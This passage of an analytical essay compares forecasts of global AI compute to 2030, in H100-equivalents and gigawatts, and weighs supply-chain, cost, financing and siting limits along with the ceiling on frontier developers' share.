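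Neither extreme looks likely. The slowest path puts the stock at 30 million H100e at the end of 2026, a level the industry had passed by June. For the stock to reach only 150 million by the end of 2030, sales would have to average about 25 million a year from 2027, less than the roughly 32 million the industry is on course to sell in 2026. The fastest path would need more power than the combined capacity of all power plants in the United States, which is about 1,300 gigawatts.

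A more useful lower case assumes that annual spending stays at its 2026 level. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continued, the stock would still reach about 310 million H100e by the end of 2030.

Forecasters have also made large errors over much shorter periods. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* reports that the consultancy once expected the market for AI chips to reach $125 billion in 2027 and now expects $720 billion. The consultancy also raised its estimate of TSMC's 2025 packaging capacity from 25,000–30,000 wafers a month to more than 80,000. Dean's forecast also depended on packaging capacity, so an error of that size would have changed it a great deal.

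### Supply-chain forecasts

Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race, builds on newer work by the AI 2027 team. In 2025, the team projected 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the revised 2030 figure as 300 gigawatts and extends the projection to 373 gigawatts in 2031.

The main reason for the reduction is the limited number of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on advanced chips. Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 on, they could produce enough chips for 780–870 gigawatts. Reaching 373 gigawatts from today's base would take about 40–44% of that capacity. This is possible, but phones and other products also need chips made on these machines, which leaves limited room for faster growth.

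In the forecast, annual growth falls from 3.4 times in the past to 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031. The slowdown may be partly due to a change of units. The 3.4 matches Epoch AI's growth rate for computing power, while the later figures describe electrical power in gigawatts, which grows more slowly because chips become more efficient.

Dean also expected wafers to limit chip production after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. With chips still improving by 1.35 times a year, that would take the AI 2027 forecast from 100 million H100e to about 660 million by the end of 2030.

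Europe 2031's default forecast divides the 2031 total as follows:

| Location | Share in 2031 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 255 |
| China | 15% | 56 |
| Europe | slightly over 5% | 21 |
| Everywhere else | 11% | 41 |

The European figure comes from a list of existing and announced data centers of at least 10 megawatts and assumes that companies will build most of them. France would have 37% of Europe's compute. Europe's share would peak at 8% in 2028. In a second version, European governments pursue a much more ambitious policy and Europe's share reaches 15% in 2031, with most of the gain coming from the United States' share.

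The current European share of about 5% may be too high. The same list shows Europe reaching about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If the world total doubles from 30 gigawatts during the year, Europe's share would be only around 3%, though the list may be missing sites.

The AI 2027 forecast divides compute very differently, with 84% in the United States, 16% in China and practically nothing elsewhere by 2030. It puts the American share at 87% in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with customs data that place 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States. The 87% figure is closer to the American share when compute is counted by owner rather than location. China's share would also be lower if measured in H100e.

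### Announcements, electricity and spending

Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up the AI clusters in Epoch AI's older database that owners planned to finish by 2030. The figures are in 16-bit operations per second, and an H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> of these:

| Location | Running in July 2025, H100e | Running or planned by end of 2026 | Running or planned by end of 2030 |
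|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4 million | 10 million | 41 million |
| European Union | 0.08 million | 0.26 million | 2.6 million |
| Everywhere else except China | 0.2 million | 1.3 million | 32 million |

The 2030 total is 76 million H100e, less than twice what the industry had already sold by September 2026. It excludes China, and the database covered only 10–20% of existing capacity. Companies also rarely announce sites four or five years ahead. The total is therefore closer to a sum of known plans than to a forecast.

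The 32 million H100e outside the United States, Europe and China is suspect for another reason. Almost 22 million of it appears only in 2030, and the planned campus in Abu Dhabi may account for most of that increase, since a 2025 ranking, probably based on the same database, gave the United Arab Emirates a similar 23 million.

Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) uses trackers of 14 large companies and 38 smaller operators to project growth from 2.3 gigawatts to 150. The 66-fold increase is not very informative, because the starting figure must use a very narrow definition. Colossus 2 and the New Carlisle site alone have about 2 gigawatts.

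Forecasts of electricity use tend to be lower. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency projects that the electricity use of AI-focused data centers will triple by 2030. If capacity also tripled from 30 gigawatts, it would reach 90. The agency thinks equipment shortages make faster growth less likely in the near term, but that electricity use could follow a higher path after 2030 as suppliers expand.

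These forecasts can become outdated quickly, as an older one for electricity shows. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes a joint report by Epoch AI and EPRI, a power research institute, that projected growth in American AI capacity from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. Epoch AI's site database now implies about 43 gigawatts in operation worldwide. If 72% of that is in the United States, the country has about 31 gigawatts, or about three-fifths of the 50 projected for 2030, with four years to go.

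Converting a spending forecast into compute requires an assumed price. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* quotes an IDC forecast that AI infrastructure investment will pass $1 trillion a year by 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025. At Dean's total cost of $25,000 per H100e, $318 billion would have bought about 13 million H100e, roughly what the industry sold that year. If spending grows as IDC expects and each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, the stock would reach about 460 million H100e by the end of 2030. This projection is already too low, because it implies that the industry will add 22 million H100e in 2026, about as much as it sold in the first nine months of that year.

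The table converts gigawatts to H100e, or the reverse, with the same range of efficiencies as before:

| Projection | Method | Gigawatts in 2030 | H100e in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised AI 2027 figure, from Europe 2031 | Supply chain | 300 | 540 million – 1.1 billion |
| Dean, extended past 2027 | Supply chain | 180–370 | 660 million |
| Structure Research | Company and operator trackers | 150 | 270–540 million |
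| IDC, from Chip Briefing | Spending | 130–260 | 460 million |
| IEA | Electricity | 90 | 160–320 million |
| Federal Reserve | Announced clusters | 20–40 | 76 million |

Excluding the Federal Reserve's partial tally, the projections range from 160 million to 1.1 billion H100e. The low end would require buyers to spend less than they do now, so a range of about 300 million to 1.1 billion seems more reasonable, though the top of that range is still almost four times the bottom.

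### What could slow growth

Reaching the higher projections would be very expensive. The Stargate data centers that companies are building for OpenAI in the United States are a $500 billion project, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects that they will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. That is about $55 billion per gigawatt. At the same price, going from 30 to 300 gigawatts would cost about $15 trillion, or $3 trillion a year for five years.

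The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Even if all of it went to AI data centers, it would pay for only about 55 gigawatts.

Companies will also have to borrow more. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the same five companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Growth would then depend more on lenders and shareholders, who could lose confidence if AI revenue disappointed them. But in a study of Anthropic's buildout published that August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers.

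Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product. Investors want to see results before paying for the next step. On a simple extrapolation, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. Construction shows little sign of slowing so far, since the record for a single data center has been doubling every seven months.

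Memory and electricity could constrain growth in compute sooner. If the HBM shortage keeps memory prices high, each dollar will buy less compute than these projections assume. An electricity shortage would first show up as a widening gap between chips sold and chips running.

Local opposition is also growing. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported. Developers can often build somewhere else, so the votes may affect where compute is built more than how much is built. If many more places vote the same way, developers will take longer to find sites with enough power.

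### What could speed it up

Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is outgrowing supply, which is the strongest reason to expect faster growth. If customers keep paying for tokens, chipmakers have good reason to expand faster than they planned, as TSMC did with packaging.

Better AI could also raise the limit on spending. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the largest models could make sense if AI automates a significant part of the economy. If the labs' revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. AI might also help design better chips, although factories would still take years to expand.

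### The ceiling on frontier developers' share

The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's total, so their share of it has been rising. Josh You of Epoch AI points out that this can't continue for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their fleets every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would grow by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

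If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, the two companies' share would reach 100% sooner, in less than three and a half years. They would have to slow down well before that, because Google, Meta and many others need compute for their own work.

Recent spending fits the argument. Anthropic's compute bill has grown from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

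After reaching the ceiling, frontier developers could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry did. With chips improving by 30% a year, spending would have to triple each year. Total AI capital spending in 2026 is close to $1 trillion a year, according to You, or almost 1% of world output. If it were still $1 trillion in 2027, tripling it twice would bring it to about $9 trillion in 2029, or around 8% of today's world output. You thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

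The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the date is uncertain because it depends on how quickly other users give up compute. Many of them have profitable uses for it. Meta, for example, will not readily take chips away from the systems that choose its advertisements.

Dean's forecast faces the same limit. In it, the leading developer's compute grows 3.4 times a year through 2027, partly because its share of the world total grows about 1.5 times a year. By December 2027, frontier development uses about three-quarters of the world's compute. If the leader's share then stopped rising and wafer supply slowed chip production as Dean expects, its compute would only double in 2028 and grow more slowly after that.

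Such a slowdown would not stop AI progress. You notes that the stock of compute would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and developers could still train new models with the compute they had. Better training methods would then account for a larger share of the improvement in models.
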